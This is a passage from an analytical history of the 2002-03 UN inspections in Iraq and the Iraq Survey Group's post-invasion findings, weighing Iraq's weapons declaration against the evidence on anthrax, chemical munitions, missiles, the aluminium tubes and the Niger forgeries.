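Inspectors had more difficulty interviewing scientists in private. Many would talk only if an Iraqi official was present or they could tape the conversation. UNMOVIC asked for 54 private interviews and got 14. Blix suggested that the scientists might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. A scientist with no secrets would have wanted that proof too, so the refusals were weak evidence of hidden weapons. They also deprived Iraq of witnesses who might have supported its account.

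### Where the intelligence led

Governments gave UNMOVIC a growing number of tips. One led inspectors to a scientist's home, where they found a box of papers, many of them about using lasers to enrich uranium. Blix said there were about 3,000 pages, while UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* gives the number as 2,000. Blix suspected Iraq was hiding documents in private houses, but Iraqi officials said researchers sometimes took work home. ElBaradei told the Council on 14 February that the papers concerned work the IAEA already knew about.

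Other tips led to places with no banned items, though inspectors sometimes found conventional munitions there. These visits showed that Iraq was moving ordinary weapons around the country, so a photograph of trucks at a depot was not necessarily evidence of chemical weapons. Blix made this point about one of Powell's examples, a munitions depot where American analysts had identified decontamination trucks. Iraq had declared the site, and the two satellite pictures of it were taken weeks apart. Blix thought the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

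Several governments described mobile biological plants made up of three trucks, one with fermenters, one with mixing tanks and one with equipment to process the product. UNMOVIC had no access to the people behind these reports. Its inspectors searched for the trucks and found food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and large containers of seed-processing equipment.

Inspectors also went to Djerf al Nadaf, where Curveball claimed to have worked. The Los Angeles Times later reported that they searched the site on 8 February, three days after Powell's speech. The warehouse had no garage doors at its ends, and a solid wall ran around most of it, so trucks could not have moved as Curveball had described. Samples from the building showed no trace of biological agents. The CIA withdrew his reports 15 months later.

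Inspectors also found none of the underground factories that informants had reported all over Iraq, including beneath a hospital in Baghdad. They searched wherever the location was clear enough, sometimes with ground-penetrating radar, but many reports were too vague to check. UNMOVIC did not rule out underground or mobile plants, because inspectors might miss a hidden entrance and Iraq could have taken a plant apart before they arrived. Blix told the Council that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

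### Empty warheads and undeclared equipment

In January 2003 inspectors found 12 empty warheads for 122 mm chemical rockets in a bunker 170 kilometres south-west of Baghdad. The bunker was fairly new, so somebody must have moved the warheads there in the past few years. Iraq then reported four more at another depot, where inspectors found a further two.

Iraq had not declared any of these warheads. At first it said it had overlooked them in 1991 and that they came from a batch of about 2,000. In February an Iraqi commission said instead that the 12 came from a batch of fewer than 20, which Iraq had received in 1989 for training and copying. In *An Update on Inspection*, Blix (2003) said the warheads might be leftovers, or "the tip of a submerged iceberg". Later searches found very few others, which made it more likely that they were leftovers, but their omission still made the declaration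 inaccurate.

Inspectors also found an undeclared drone with a wingspan of 7.45 metres, a part for a cluster bomb designed to spread chemical or biological agents, fuel tanks that Iraq had modified in a way that might allow spraying, and a litre or less of an ingredient for mustard gas. All of these needed explaining, but none showed that Iraq had a usable chemical or biological weapon.

### The Al Samoud 2 missile

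The most serious violation was the Al Samoud 2, a missile that Iraq had declared. Iraq had already reported a flight of 183 kilometres, above the 150-kilometre limit. It had also widened the missile's body to 760 millimetres, although UNSCOM had told it in 1994 to stay below 600. To power the missile, Iraq had illegally imported about 380 anti-aircraft missile engines. The Arms Control Association says Iraq declared 131 of these, while UNMOVIC wrote that it declared approximately 380.

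Iraqi officials maintained that the finished missile would stay within the 150-kilometre limit. Blix considered the test flights, and in February UNMOVIC also brought together missile experts from several countries to study Iraq's own data for two days. They concluded unanimously that both versions of the missile could exceed the limit, and Blix ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles.

Iraq objected, then gave in and began destroying the missiles on 1 March. By 17 March it had destroyed 72 missiles and 47 warheads under supervision, according to a joint statement by the inspectors (IAEA, 2003). In June, *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (Blix, 2003) gave a lower figure of 50 out of 75 deployed missiles. The figures may differ because the higher one includes missiles that Iraq had not deployed. Half the warheads and nearly all the engines were still intact when the inspectors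 left.

The experts had confirmed the American complaint of December that the missile's range exceeded the limit, though its longest test flight was only 33 kilometres over. Inspectors also looked for signs that Iraq was planning a much longer-range version. The wider body could have held two engines side by side, for instance. UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) says inspectors found no evidence of such a plan, although some equipment that might have been meant for an extra booster stage still needed explaining.

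### The aluminium tubes

Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of strong aluminium-alloy tubes, and officials in Jordan seized a shipment in 2001. Iraq said the tubes were for 81 mm artillery rockets, but the CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges.

A gas centrifuge contains a fast-spinning tube called a rotor. The rotation pushes the heavier molecules of a uranium gas towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in the isotope needed for a bomb. A faster rotor separates the gas better, but the stress on its wall rises with the square of the speed:

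stress ≈ density × (wall speed)²

The highest speed at which a thin rotor wall can spin without breaking is roughly the square root of its material's strength-to-density ratio. That is about 420 metres per second for a strong aluminium alloy and about 180 for ordinary steel. A rotor also has to be almost perfectly round and balanced, or it will shake itself apart.

The CIA argued that the aluminum tubes were meant for centrifuges because the alloy was strong enough and Iraq had asked for very precise dimensions. Powell told the Security Council on 5 February that the tubes were more precise than American rockets required, and that Iraq had kept tightening the specifications. He asked why Iraq would go to such trouble over a rocket that would soon be destroyed in use. He also acknowledged that experts disagreed about the tubes.

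The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were too narrow, too long and too thick-walled to make good rotors. Before 1991 Iraq had worked on better designs using stronger materials. The tubes did match the ones Iraq already used in its 81 mm rockets. A rocket casing also has to be light, and strong enough to contain the pressure of the burning fuel, so the alloy fitted both explanations.

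The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the specialists' view and dissented from the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002. It pointed out that Iraq wanted a very large number of tubes and had made unusually little effort to hide the purchase. The Energy Department rejected the argument about the tubes but agreed for other reasons that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. Its agreement gave the overall conclusion more support than the evidence about the tubes justified.

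Unlike either side in Washington, the IAEA could question the engineers and read their files. Iraq gave it design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. ElBaradei reported the results on 7 March in the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. Before 1987, Iraqi engineers had set the dimensions by measuring a small number of imported rockets. Their copies worked badly, and as the project kept failing, a series of committees changed the specifications to try to improve the rockets. This explained the repeated changes that Powell had questioned.

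The IAEA concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way. The Iraq Survey Group later broadly agreed. The IAEA also checked magnets Iraq had bought, because centrifuges can use magnetic bearings. It traced earlier purchases to missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones, and found that none of the magnets Iraq had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge.

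Many of Iraq's attempts to buy such goods broke the sanctions, and its declaration gave no details of the tube purchases. The American government correctly identified this omission, but it misjudged what Iraq was hiding.

### The Niger documents

The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger was easier to test, because it depended on documents. Several governments gave the IAEA papers describing a sale agreed between 1999 and 2001. When the IAEA asked about the papers, both countries denied any deal. Iraq said the reports might have arisen from an Iraqi official's visit to Niger and other African countries in February 1999.

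Because the denials proved little, the IAEA obtained genuine correspondence from several parts of Niger's government and compared its form, layout, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers. According to Washington Post sources cited by Democracy Now!, some names and titles in the papers did not match the people who held those offices at the time. Outside experts agreed with the IAEA that the papers were not authentic, and ElBaradei reported this to the Council on 7 March.

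The work took weeks. The Post's sources said American intelligence had reviewed the same papers extensively, and one official admitted, "We fell for it."

The IAEA limited its finding to the "specific allegations", which it called unfounded, and said it would follow up any further evidence. The forged contract did not prove that Iraq had never discussed uranium with anyone, but the IAEA also reported that it had seen no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. The State Department's December complaint about Niger now had no documents to support it.

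### Iraq tries to prove what it destroyed

In late January, Iraq began to offer evidence about its secret destruction of weapons in 1991. On 12 February it gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who had taken part in destroying chemical weapons. Blix welcomed the list, but in March he said that if Iraq knew in such detail who had done the work, it must surely also have records of how much they had destroyed.

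The most productive effort was at Al-Aziziyah, a firing range where Iraq said it had destroyed 157 R-400 bombs filled with biological agents. UNSCOM had stopped digging there because of unexploded munitions. Iraqi workers resumed the excavation in February 2003, with inspectors watching, and recovered evidence of 104 bombs. With the 24 that UNMOVIC credited to UNSCOM's earlier digging, this accounted for 128 of the 157. Liquid from two intact bombs tested positive for anthrax, and later genetic tests identified the strain that Iraq said it had used.

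This was strong evidence that Iraq had told the truth about destroying many of these bombs, but it could not show how many Iraq had made. Iraq had changed its production figures for R-400s several times, and the base plates of biological and chemical versions looked the same. UNMOVIC therefore considered the question unresolved.

Iraq also proposed testing soil to measure the anthrax and the VX ingredients it said it had poured onto the ground. UNSCOM's samples had shown which substances were dumped but not how much, and UNMOVIC's experts were not hopeful that new tests would do better. Even a reliable figure for the anthrax destroyed would not have established how much Iraq had produced.

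In its final account of the inspections, summarised in the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003), UNMOVIC said that its long list of unaccounted-for items had not become shorter. This was accurate but understated the progress, because an issue stayed on the list until UNMOVIC could close it. Finding 104 bombs, for example, did not shorten the list.

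### UNMOVIC's list of unresolved issues

UNMOVIC completed the list, a 173-page paper, on 6 March and offered it to Council members the next day. Its staff had grouped about 100 open questions into 29 clusters covering missiles, munitions, and chemical and biological weapons. For each cluster, they set out the history, gave their own assessment and suggested what Iraq could do. The suggestions were partly meant to protect Iraq by making it harder for anyone to demand more evidence after it had supplied what UNMOVIC asked for.

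Iraq could have met some of the requests quickly if it had wanted to. UNMOVIC asked it to provide employment records since 1998 for its former weapons scientists and to name the foreign suppliers of goods it had described as bought on the "local market". In the missile field alone, inspectors had counted almost 500 imports whose suppliers Iraq had not properly identified.

Other requests might have been impossible to meet. Many called for any remaining weapons or "credible evidence" of their destruction, and Iraq said it had destroyed the records as well as the weapons. UNMOVIC recognised that some questions might never have a satisfactory answer. It suggested that long-term monitoring could provide some of the missing confidence in such cases. For example, inspectors could watch the laboratories and factories where Iraq might make more anthrax, even if they could not establish what had happened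 to a batch in 1991.

The paper contains far less about the years after 1998, because UNMOVIC had little information about them. Inspectors had found only modest changes in civilian industry. Iraq had built no significant new chemical plants, and its one new biological fermentation plant was for making alcohol. Iraq had been much more active in developing missiles. UNMOVIC had detected no banned chemical or biological work from this period, but it did not treat this as proof that there had been none. Its strongest suspicion was that Iraq had kept 10,000 litres of anthrax from the old programme.

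### Three reports to the Security Council

Blix's three public briefings became more favourable to Iraq as its cooperation improved. He gave the last, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), on 7 March.

| Subject | 27 January | 14 February | 7 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to sites | Prompt, with one exception | "Without problems" | "Relatively few difficulties" |
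| Help with open questions | No "genuine acceptance" of disarmament | Possibly "a more active attitude", but no new evidence | Many initiatives, but not "immediate" cooperation |
| Private interviews | None of the 11 people asked had agreed | Three had taken place | 10 of the 38 people asked had agreed |
| Surveillance aircraft | Iraq would not guarantee the safety of U-2 flights | Flights due to start within days | American and French aircraft in use |
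| Al Samoud 2 | Possibly illegal | Illegal | 34 destroyed |
| Time needed | No estimate | "Could still be short" if Iraq cooperated fully | Months |

Blix's January report was the harshest. He contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had chosen to give up its nuclear weapons and welcomed inspectors. He again refused to presume Iraq innocent, but he did not presume it guilty either. In February he said that many weapons were unaccounted for but that nobody should "jump to the conclusion that they exist".

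By March Blix could report real disarmament. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," he said of the missiles' destruction. But he also said that Iraq had become more active only at the end of January, though the Council had demanded immediate cooperation in November. Supporters and opponents of war could both quote him. He estimated that resolving the main remaining tasks would take "not ... years, nor weeks, but months", even if Iraq helped and outside pressure continued. Monitoring would continue after that.

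ElBaradei's reports were clearer. In January he asked for a few more months, which he called "a valuable investment in peace" (UN News, 2003). On 7 March he said the IAEA had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He added that most of the industrial sites his inspectors visited had deteriorated badly since the late 1990s, which would have made such a programme harder to run.

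### Whether inspections could succeed without Iraq's help

American and British officials argued that inspectors could not disarm a country determined to resist them. Both governments had already judged that Saddam had the weapons, and a British statement quoted in *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003* said the inspectors' job was to report whether he was "fully co-operating".

The record of earlier inspections gave this argument some support. Blix acknowledged in June that nearly all the weapons UNSCOM destroyed were ones Iraq had declared or left at declared sites. UNSCOM inspected Al-Hakam in 1991 without finding conclusive evidence that it was a biological weapons plant, and Iraq did not admit that it was one until 1995. At the Council's meeting on 7 March, according to the United Nations, some members said that Iraq had disarmed only because of the imminent threat of force.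 Blix also thought that outside pressure had probably helped with access, but no government could keep an army on Iraq's borders indefinitely.

These were good reasons to doubt that inspectors could prove Iraq had nothing, but much weaker reasons to ignore what inspectors found when they checked a particular claim. Governments had said that Iraq wanted certain tubes for centrifuges, had bought uranium from a certain country and had assembled trucks in a certain warehouse. Inspectors checked all three claims, and the evidence supported none of them. If inspections served only to measure Iraq's cooperation, no such result could have counted in its favour.

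The inspectors' findings should have changed minds most about nuclear weapons. Enriching uranium takes specialised equipment and a lot of space, and IAEA inspectors had checked the buildings that satellite images showed Iraq had put up or rebuilt since 1998. They had also undermined the two best-known pieces of evidence for a revived nuclear programme, and by 7 March little evidence for one remained.

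The inspections left more doubt about chemical and biological weapons. All 550 missing mustard shells would have fitted into one small building, and no one could search every building in Iraq. The results were stronger evidence against large stocks and active production, which would have needed plants, workers and deliveries. Inspectors had also visited sites chosen by the governments that were most confident Iraq was armed. If those governments had known where the weapons were, inspectors should have found them on at least some of these visits. How much an analyst should have lowered the odds that Iraq had such weapons depends on how often inspectors would have found weapons that existed, but the "high confidence" of October 2002 was no longer justified.

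The Council could not agree on what to do. On 24 February, France and Russia proposed giving the inspectors a defined list of tasks and asking for a progress report 120 days after the Council approved the list. They accepted that inspections could not continue indefinitely. On 7 March, the United States, Britain and Spain proposed declaring that Iraq had missed its final opportunity unless it cooperated by 17 March. They could not win enough support and never put their draft to a vote.

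Annan announced on 17 March that the UN was withdrawing the inspectors, and they left the next day. On 19 March, according to his book *Disarming Iraq*, Blix presented the Council with a draft programme for the remaining work. The invasion began the same day.

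## Checking the declaration against what was found after the invasion

During the invasion, a US military unit followed the advancing troops from one suspected weapons site to the next and found no stocks. In May 2003, American officials created the Iraq Survey Group to carry out a proper investigation. Unlike Blix's inspectors, its members could question senior Iraqis in custody, read captured government files and search palaces and barracks with no Iraqi government to object.

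### How the Group worked

The Group had about 1,600 people, including support staff and contractors, according to Charles Duelfer's *Finding the Truth*, an article for a CIA journal. They came from the United States, Britain and Australia and worked from one of Saddam's palaces near Baghdad airport. An American general ran the organisation, and an adviser appointed by the head of the CIA directed the investigation. The first adviser was David Kay, who had led the inspection team that Iraqi personnel fired warning shots at in June 1991. In October 2003, he told Congress that his first results were only a "snapshot" (Kay 2003, *Statement on the Interim Progress Report*). By the time he left Iraq in December, he had concluded that there was no stockpile. Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, replaced him in January 2004 and widened the inquiry to ask why Saddam had built weapons at some times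 and destroyed them at others.

American agencies had listed more than 500 suspect sites before the war. The Group visited many of them, often after looters had stripped them. It found no stockpiles but did find some activities and materials that Iraq should have declared. Hundreds of linguists, mostly in Qatar, worked through thousands of boxes of documents that troops had seized. Some of the papers that looked most interesting were forgeries. Tips about hidden weapons were almost never useful, and many came from people hoping for a reward.

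The Group's best information came from interviews with hundreds of Iraqis who had worked on the weapons or served close to Saddam. After American troops captured Saddam on 13 December 2003, one FBI agent talked with him for several hours a day over several months. Saddam spoke cautiously, but he wanted to influence how history would remember him.

These interviews had serious weaknesses. Many prisoners expected to face trial, and interrogators noticed that they blamed people who were dead or missing, or repeated what the Americans already knew. Scientists who were still free were willing to help at first, but they began to avoid the Group after American officials said publicly that weapons technicians might be prosecuted. They also stayed away because they feared revenge from insurgents. A frightened witness has good reason to deny working on weapons, so the denials would have been weak evidence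 on their own. But they largely agreed with the documents and the evidence at the sites, and a prisoner who knew of a hidden stock would have had valuable information to trade.

### The Group's conclusion on stocks

The Iraq Survey Group's final report, dated 30 September 2004, appeared under Duelfer's official title, Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI). The Group wrote that it had "not found evidence" that Saddam possessed stocks of banned weapons in 2003 (Special Advisor to the DCI, 2004). It could not rule out that Iraq still had some weapons, but judged that any that remained were "not of a militarily significant capability".

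Duelfer went further when he presented the report to the Senate, saying "it's my judgement that retained stocks do not exist," according to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster. He could not rule out that Iraq had moved some material abroad, but RFE/RL reported that he thought this unlikely. In addenda published in March 2005, the Iraq Survey Group judged an official transfer of weapons to Syria unlikely, though the violence in Iraq had prevented it from finishing that inquiry. It also expected people to keep finding small numbers of old, degraded chemical weapons.

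The Group could not be more definite because Iraq had so many ordinary munitions, at least 600,000 tons by the Group's estimate. The Group had reviewed at most about a tenth of them, and its experts had fully examined less than 0.25 per cent of more than 10,000 weapons caches.

Before the war, American analysts had concluded from satellite images that Iraq was probably moving chemical munitions to supply points all over the country. The Group's search was strong evidence against that, but weak evidence against one small hoard. If searchers check a tenth of all caches at random, they will miss a single chemical cache nine times out of ten. The chance that they miss all of 20 chemical caches is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and for 40 it is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. The Group also did better than a random search, because it began with the most likely places. It investigated the depot at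 Musayyib, which analysts had thought the most suspicious, and found that there had been no chemical weapons activity there. Coalition troops had meanwhile destroyed more than 243,000 tons of captured munitions without any known release of chemicals.

Several Iraqi officers also argued that Saddam would have used such weapons to save himself if he had had them. The Group considered whether the invasion had moved too fast for him to use them. However, an officer who remembered the chemical attacks on Iran said that in 2003 there were none of the usual preparations, such as warning troops to put on protective clothing or telling commanders to expect a special ammunition convoy.

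### The main claims

Iraq's declaration compares with the Group's findings as follows:

| Field | What Iraq declared | What officials alleged | What the Group found | How certain the finding is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No weapons work since 1998 | Iraq had restarted its programme | Saddam ended the programme in 1991, with no concerted effort to restart it | High |
| Chemical | No weapons left | Up to 500 tonnes of agent and new production | Iraq destroyed its hidden stockpile in 1991, and there were no credible signs of later production | High for large stocks and production, lower for 550 mustard shells |
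| Biological | No weapons or agent left | Filled weapons and mobile plants | No weapons programme after 1996 and no mobile plants, but probably more anthrax made before 1991 than Iraq admitted | High for weapons and plants, moderate for the anthrax |
| Missiles | Nothing that could fly beyond 150 km | Up to 20 old missiles with a 650 km range, and work on a new one | No sign of old missiles after 1991, but an illegal short-range missile and designs for much larger ones | High, though witnesses disagree about who ordered some designs |
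| Drones | Small drones with no link to biological weapons | Drones for spraying biological agents | Small drones, with no evidence that Iraq designed them to spray agents | Fairly high |

The finding on drones appears in the account that the Silberman-Robb commission gave of the Group's work.

The Group never judged the declaration as a whole. It came closest in the summary on missiles, in the key findings that begin with *Regime Strategic Intent*. There it noted that the declaration "was judged to be incomplete and a rehash of old information", but had provided details of two missiles, new missile facilities and new drone designs. It did not say who had made this judgment, and the phrase may refer to the reactions of December 2002. Calling the declaration broadly accurate is therefore an inference from the Group's findings about weapons. The inference is sound for Iraq's central claim,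 but much of what Iraq wrote about its past was false or incomplete.

### The anthrax that Iraq did not declare

The declaration's worst falsehood concerned anthrax. Iraq declared that it had made 8,445 litres, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded in its annex *Bulk BW Agents* (BW stands for biological warfare) that Iraq had probably made thousands of litres more.

A former worker in the programme told the Group that about 550 kg of the peptone Iraq had reported lost had been used to make anthrax, which supported UNSCOM's old suspicion about the loss. Another Iraqi said that production at Al-Hakam had continued until the day before the Gulf War began in January 1991, although Iraq had declared that it stopped at the end of 1990. He also said that the vaccine plant at Daura had made anthrax, which Iraq denied. A manager at that plant remembered smelling peptone from a closed-off area two or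 three times a week for a year.

The Group tried repeatedly to confirm these accounts but found no physical evidence. However, the accounts were consistent with each other and with the traces of anthrax that UN inspectors had found at the vaccine plant, so undeclared production is likely, though not proven.

Rihab Taha, who had run the bacterial work, told the Group what had happened to some of the anthrax. The Washington Times (2005) drew attention to her account the following March. Her staff had taken anthrax from Al-Hakam in April 1991 and stored it in a bungalow near Saddam's palace at Radwaniyah, 20 miles west of Baghdad. Later that year they treated it with chemicals to deactivate it and poured it onto ground surrounded by the barracks of Saddam's special guard. They never told the UN about this site, mainly because they feared what Saddam's officials would do if they found out.

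The newspaper thought this appeared to explain what had happened to the missing anthrax. The Group was more cautious, partly because other witnesses described other dumping sites. One scientist said that Iraq had destroyed three tons at the Al-Aziziyah range, and one of Taha's assistants had told UN inspectors in 1997 that he emptied tanks of anthrax in the desert north of Baghdad. The Group had no proof that Iraq had destroyed all of the anthrax, but it thought there was "only a very small chance" that any of the undeclared anthrax had survived until 2003.

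UNMOVIC was therefore right to distrust Iraq's production figures and to doubt that all the anthrax taken from Al-Hakam had gone back there for destruction. But it was probably wrong that 10,000 litres might still exist, which was the point that mattered most in March 2003.

The declaration reused Iraq's 1997 biological disclosure and so repeated the false account. In the report's chapter *Biological Warfare*, the Group wrote that Iraq "continued to present information known to be untrue" until the war. The Group could not establish how many senior officials knew the account was false. General Amin, who oversaw the declaration, and Amir al-Sa'adi, who defended it in public, may both have believed what it said about the anthrax.

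The declaration had smaller errors too. An Iraqi official had kept some seed stocks, the cultures used to start new batches of bacteria, and the Group recovered them in 2003. A claim to have no biological agents at all was therefore not strictly true. The Group was also unsure how many biological bombs Iraq had originally filled. It judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of the 157 it declared, along with all 25 missile warheads. Any of the other 25 bombs that survived would probably have held only degraded agent.

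### Chemical weapons and their history

Mahmud Bilal, the scientist who had supervised the destruction of the chemical weapons, gave the Group most of its information about it. He said his superiors gave him 48 hours to destroy everything hidden and, when he replied that this was impossible, told him to use the air force and the missile troops. He insisted that Iraq had described the destruction of its chemical munitions to the UN with complete accuracy.

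UN excavations supported part of Bilal's story. For example, he said that his team had mixed 157 tons of a VX ingredient with soil, and diggers had found about that amount. Other parts, such as the destruction of empty rockets, had no such support. The Special Advisor to the DCI acknowledged that relying so heavily on one man was a weakness in the analysis. Bilal also revealed that Iraq had never declared ten tons of a mustard ingredient stored in the city of Samarra. His team had forgotten it, then burned it about a month after the rest.

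The Group found that Iraq had lied about using VX. Iraq had told the UN that three VX-filled bombs were part of a storage test, but its air force had dropped them on Iran in 1988. Several sources also said that Iraq had used some of its R-400 chemical bombs against Shia rebels in March 1991. The UN had listed those bombs as accounted for without knowing this. Iraq had taken the chemical part of the declaration mainly from its 1996 account, so the declaration probably repeated the false version of these events. Iraq was concealing past attacks rather than existing weapons, but the resolution required a truthful account of both.

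The 550 mustard shells remained the most awkward problem for Iraq's central claim. Most officials told the Group that the shells had burned in an accident near Karbala. But Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister of military industry, said in August 2003 that Saddam's special guard still had all 550 at the start of that year, and that a government committee had decided to declare them just before the war. If he was right, the declaration was false about a small stock of usable weapons.

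Other members of the government gave Huwaysh's account little support. Amir Rashid, a senior weapons official, confirmed that the committee had discussed shells in February or March, but he remembered a conversation about burned ones. General Amin did not recall any discussion of the place where Huwaysh said the guard had kept the shells. In its last explanation to UNMOVIC, in March 2003, Iraq said the figure of 550 came from approximations. A government about to hand over the shells would not have said that. Nobody found the shells at the place Huwaysh named. His account is probably wrong, but the Group could not disprove it and said it was still concerned about the whereabouts of hundreds of chemical shells.

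The Group also looked for people who might have restarted the programme. It spoke to nearly 30 of about 60 key chemical weapons scientists, and none admitted to working on chemical weapons after 1991 or named anyone who had. At a drug factory in Samarra, it found undeclared steel vessels holding up to three cubic metres, which Iraq could have used to make many kinds of chemicals. Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading scientist, said that General Amin's office had not declared every chemical with a possible military use that Iraqi researchers were working on. The declaration omitted these vessels and chemicals, but the Group found no plant set up to make chemical agents.

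### Secret laboratories, missile designs and purchases

Iraq's intelligence service ran a network of laboratories in the Baghdad area that it never declared and that UNSCOM and UNMOVIC did not know about. A small team there developed poisons for killing Saddam's opponents, including ricin and aflatoxin, and tested them on people, some of whom died. The biological testing apparently continued until the mid-1990s, while work on chemicals and poisons lasted until 2003.

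Some of the equipment could have supported research on weapons for the army. The Group found no evidence that it did, but looters or Iraqi officials had emptied many of the sites before the Group arrived. Sources also reported that the service had planned to make several chemical agents, including mustard and sarin, but the Group had no evidence that it ever made them. Leaving the laboratories out of the declaration was a serious omission, and serious crimes took place in them, but they did not hold a stockpile of weapons.

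The Group's missile findings were closer to what American officials had suspected. It found plans or designs for three ballistic missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, and for a cruise missile with a range of 1,000 km. None reached production, and only one reportedly got past the design stage. According to Huwaysh, Saddam asked in early 2002 for a missile that could fly 650 to 750 km and wanted it within six months. Later that year Huwaysh told him that the proposed design, which used two anti-aircraft missile engines, would reach only 550 km and take three to five years, and Saddam left the room without comment.

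Huwaysh denied other reports that he had ordered such designs. Still, there is good evidence that the plans existed, and the Group did not include them in the missile work it said Iraq had declared. UNMOVIC had looked for signs of a twin-engine missile and found no evidence of a plan for one. The State Department was right to suspect in December 2002 that Iraq was working on something larger than it admitted. British officials were wrong, though, about the 20 old missiles. The Group found no evidence that Iraq had kept any after 1991.

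Iraq paid for its military recovery by evading sanctions. It had earned more than $11 billion outside the UN's controls since the early 1990s, about two-thirds of it through trade agreements with other governments. Iraqi intelligence officers posing as embassy commercial attachés set up front companies to buy banned goods. Iraq used such channels to obtain missile guidance systems, as well as laboratory equipment and chemicals with civilian and military uses. The Iraq Survey Group found no sign that Iraq had bought the ingredients of chemical weapons in bulk.

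Much of the smuggling was of conventional arms, and buying them broke the sanctions, but they did not belong in the declaration. Huwaysh ordered his managers to hide the records of these purchases from the inspectors. Inspectors who noticed that papers were missing could not have known whether the papers concerned nerve gas or ordinary military equipment.

The nuclear omissions were minor. Two scientists had kept documents and parts from the old enrichment programme, apparently on their own initiative and in the hope that the work would resume. Iraq was also developing a rail gun, which fires projectiles electromagnetically, and a type of laser that might have helped a future weapons programme. The Group found no indication that either was intended for such a programme.

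### Old chemical munitions

From May 2004, the Iraq Survey Group recovered dozens of chemical munitions, mostly artillery shells and rockets. Insurgents had tried to use one of them, a 152 mm shell designed to mix two ingredients into sarin, as a roadside bomb. All the munitions appeared to date from before the 1991 war. The Group could not tell whether Iraq had declared them or had tried and failed to destroy them.

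Many more chemical munitions were found later. A declassified American intelligence summary of 2006 put the total at about 500 munitions containing degraded mustard or sarin. In 2014 The New York Times reported that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical shells, warheads and bombs between 2004 and 2011. Many were rusty or empty, but some still held mustard strong enough to injure soldiers. A large share of the incidents involving these weapons happened around the ruins of Al-Muthanna, Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, where the UN already knew old munitions remained.

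These finds contradict a literal reading of the statement that Iraq had no chemical weapons. They also show how inexact Iraq's accounts were, since five thousand munitions are about 4 per cent of the nearly 128,000 it said it had held in January 1991. But they do not show that Iraq was hiding a usable stockpile, because the munitions were old and scattered, many did not work, and there is no good evidence that the government knew where most of them were. The finds also do not match what American officials alleged before the war, which was that Iraq had hundreds of tonnes of usable agent and was making more.

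### Whether anyone disproved a substantive point

Nobody ever found a stockpile or disproved the declaration's claim that Iraq had no usable arsenal and no active programme to build one. But the Security Council had also demanded a full account of Iraq's programmes, so any errors or omissions in that account would be substantive too.

By that standard the claim is wrong. Iraq concealed where it had dumped anthrax, and its own staff later admitted this. It never declared its intelligence laboratories. Its missile had already exceeded the legal range before the inspectors returned, and its old story about the three VX bombs was false. The case on the quantity of anthrax is strong but depends on a few witnesses. The faults in Iraq's account also made it reasonable for inspectors to refuse to certify it. The ISG annex concludes that the deception over the anthrax made it impossible for the UN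 to accept Iraq's account of its biological programme.

But the inspectors would not have found an arsenal if they had known about these faults. A truthful answer about Radwaniyah, for example, would have led them to a patch of contaminated ground and explained part of a gap that worried them. By lying about this, Iraq made itself look more heavily armed than it was.

### What Saddam meant to do later

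The Group also concluded that Saddam intended to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. It found in *Regime Strategic Intent* that his first aim was to end the sanctions, and that he would not risk this by restarting a programme too early. His main concern was Iran, and he was most interested in missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, though he also hoped to develop a nuclear capability in stages.

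The evidence came mostly from people who had worked closely with Saddam. His secretary said that Saddam planned to resume production after sanctions, to restore the regional balance of power. Tariq Aziz expected him to begin with the nuclear programme, but acknowledged that Saddam had never formally said so. In 1999 Saddam asked Huwaysh how long it would take to set up production of chemical agents. Huwaysh reported that mustard would take about six months, and Saddam never returned to the subject.

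Some testimony suggested otherwise. Huwaysh wrote that Saddam had told senior officials he did not intend to resume the programmes if the Security Council kept its commitments, including its stated goal of a Middle East free of such weapons. That condition left him plenty of room to change his mind. Jafar thought that Saddam would restart everything, but had never heard him say so. The Group found no written plan to resume the programmes, and no sign of interest in biological weapons at the presidential level after the mid-1990s.

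Duelfer argued that analysts should not expect to find a written plan, because Saddam often left sensitive decisions unrecorded and his ministers survived by guessing what he wanted. This is plausible, but it makes the finding difficult to test, because the absence of a written plan does not count against it. American analysts had reasoned in a similar way before the war when they failed to find the mobile plants. The Group had better grounds because it could compare statements by many of Saddam's officials, but those officials were prisoners with reasons to please their captors.

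Iraq also had some ability to act on such an intention. The Group judged that Iraq could have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. Nerve agent would have taken up to two years and required imported ingredients. Iraq could have started a basic biological programme within weeks or months of deciding to, although the Group found no indication that it was preparing one.

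Saddam's hope of starting a weapons programme later does not make the declaration false, because Iraq had to declare its weapons and programmes, not its ruler's intentions. His intentions matter more for what should have followed a true declaration, because a statement made in December 2002 could not guarantee what Iraq would do in 2005. The UN had planned for this by providing for inspectors to monitor Iraqi industry indefinitely. Saddam had objected to that arrangement since 1991, and the Group's findings suggest that it would have been needed.

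## Why Iraq could not make a true statement believed

By late 2002 Iraq could truthfully say that it had no stockpile of banned weapons, but it could prove only part of this. It had secretly destroyed most of its hidden weapons in 1991, then got rid of many of the papers that could have shown what it destroyed.

### Lost records and withheld records

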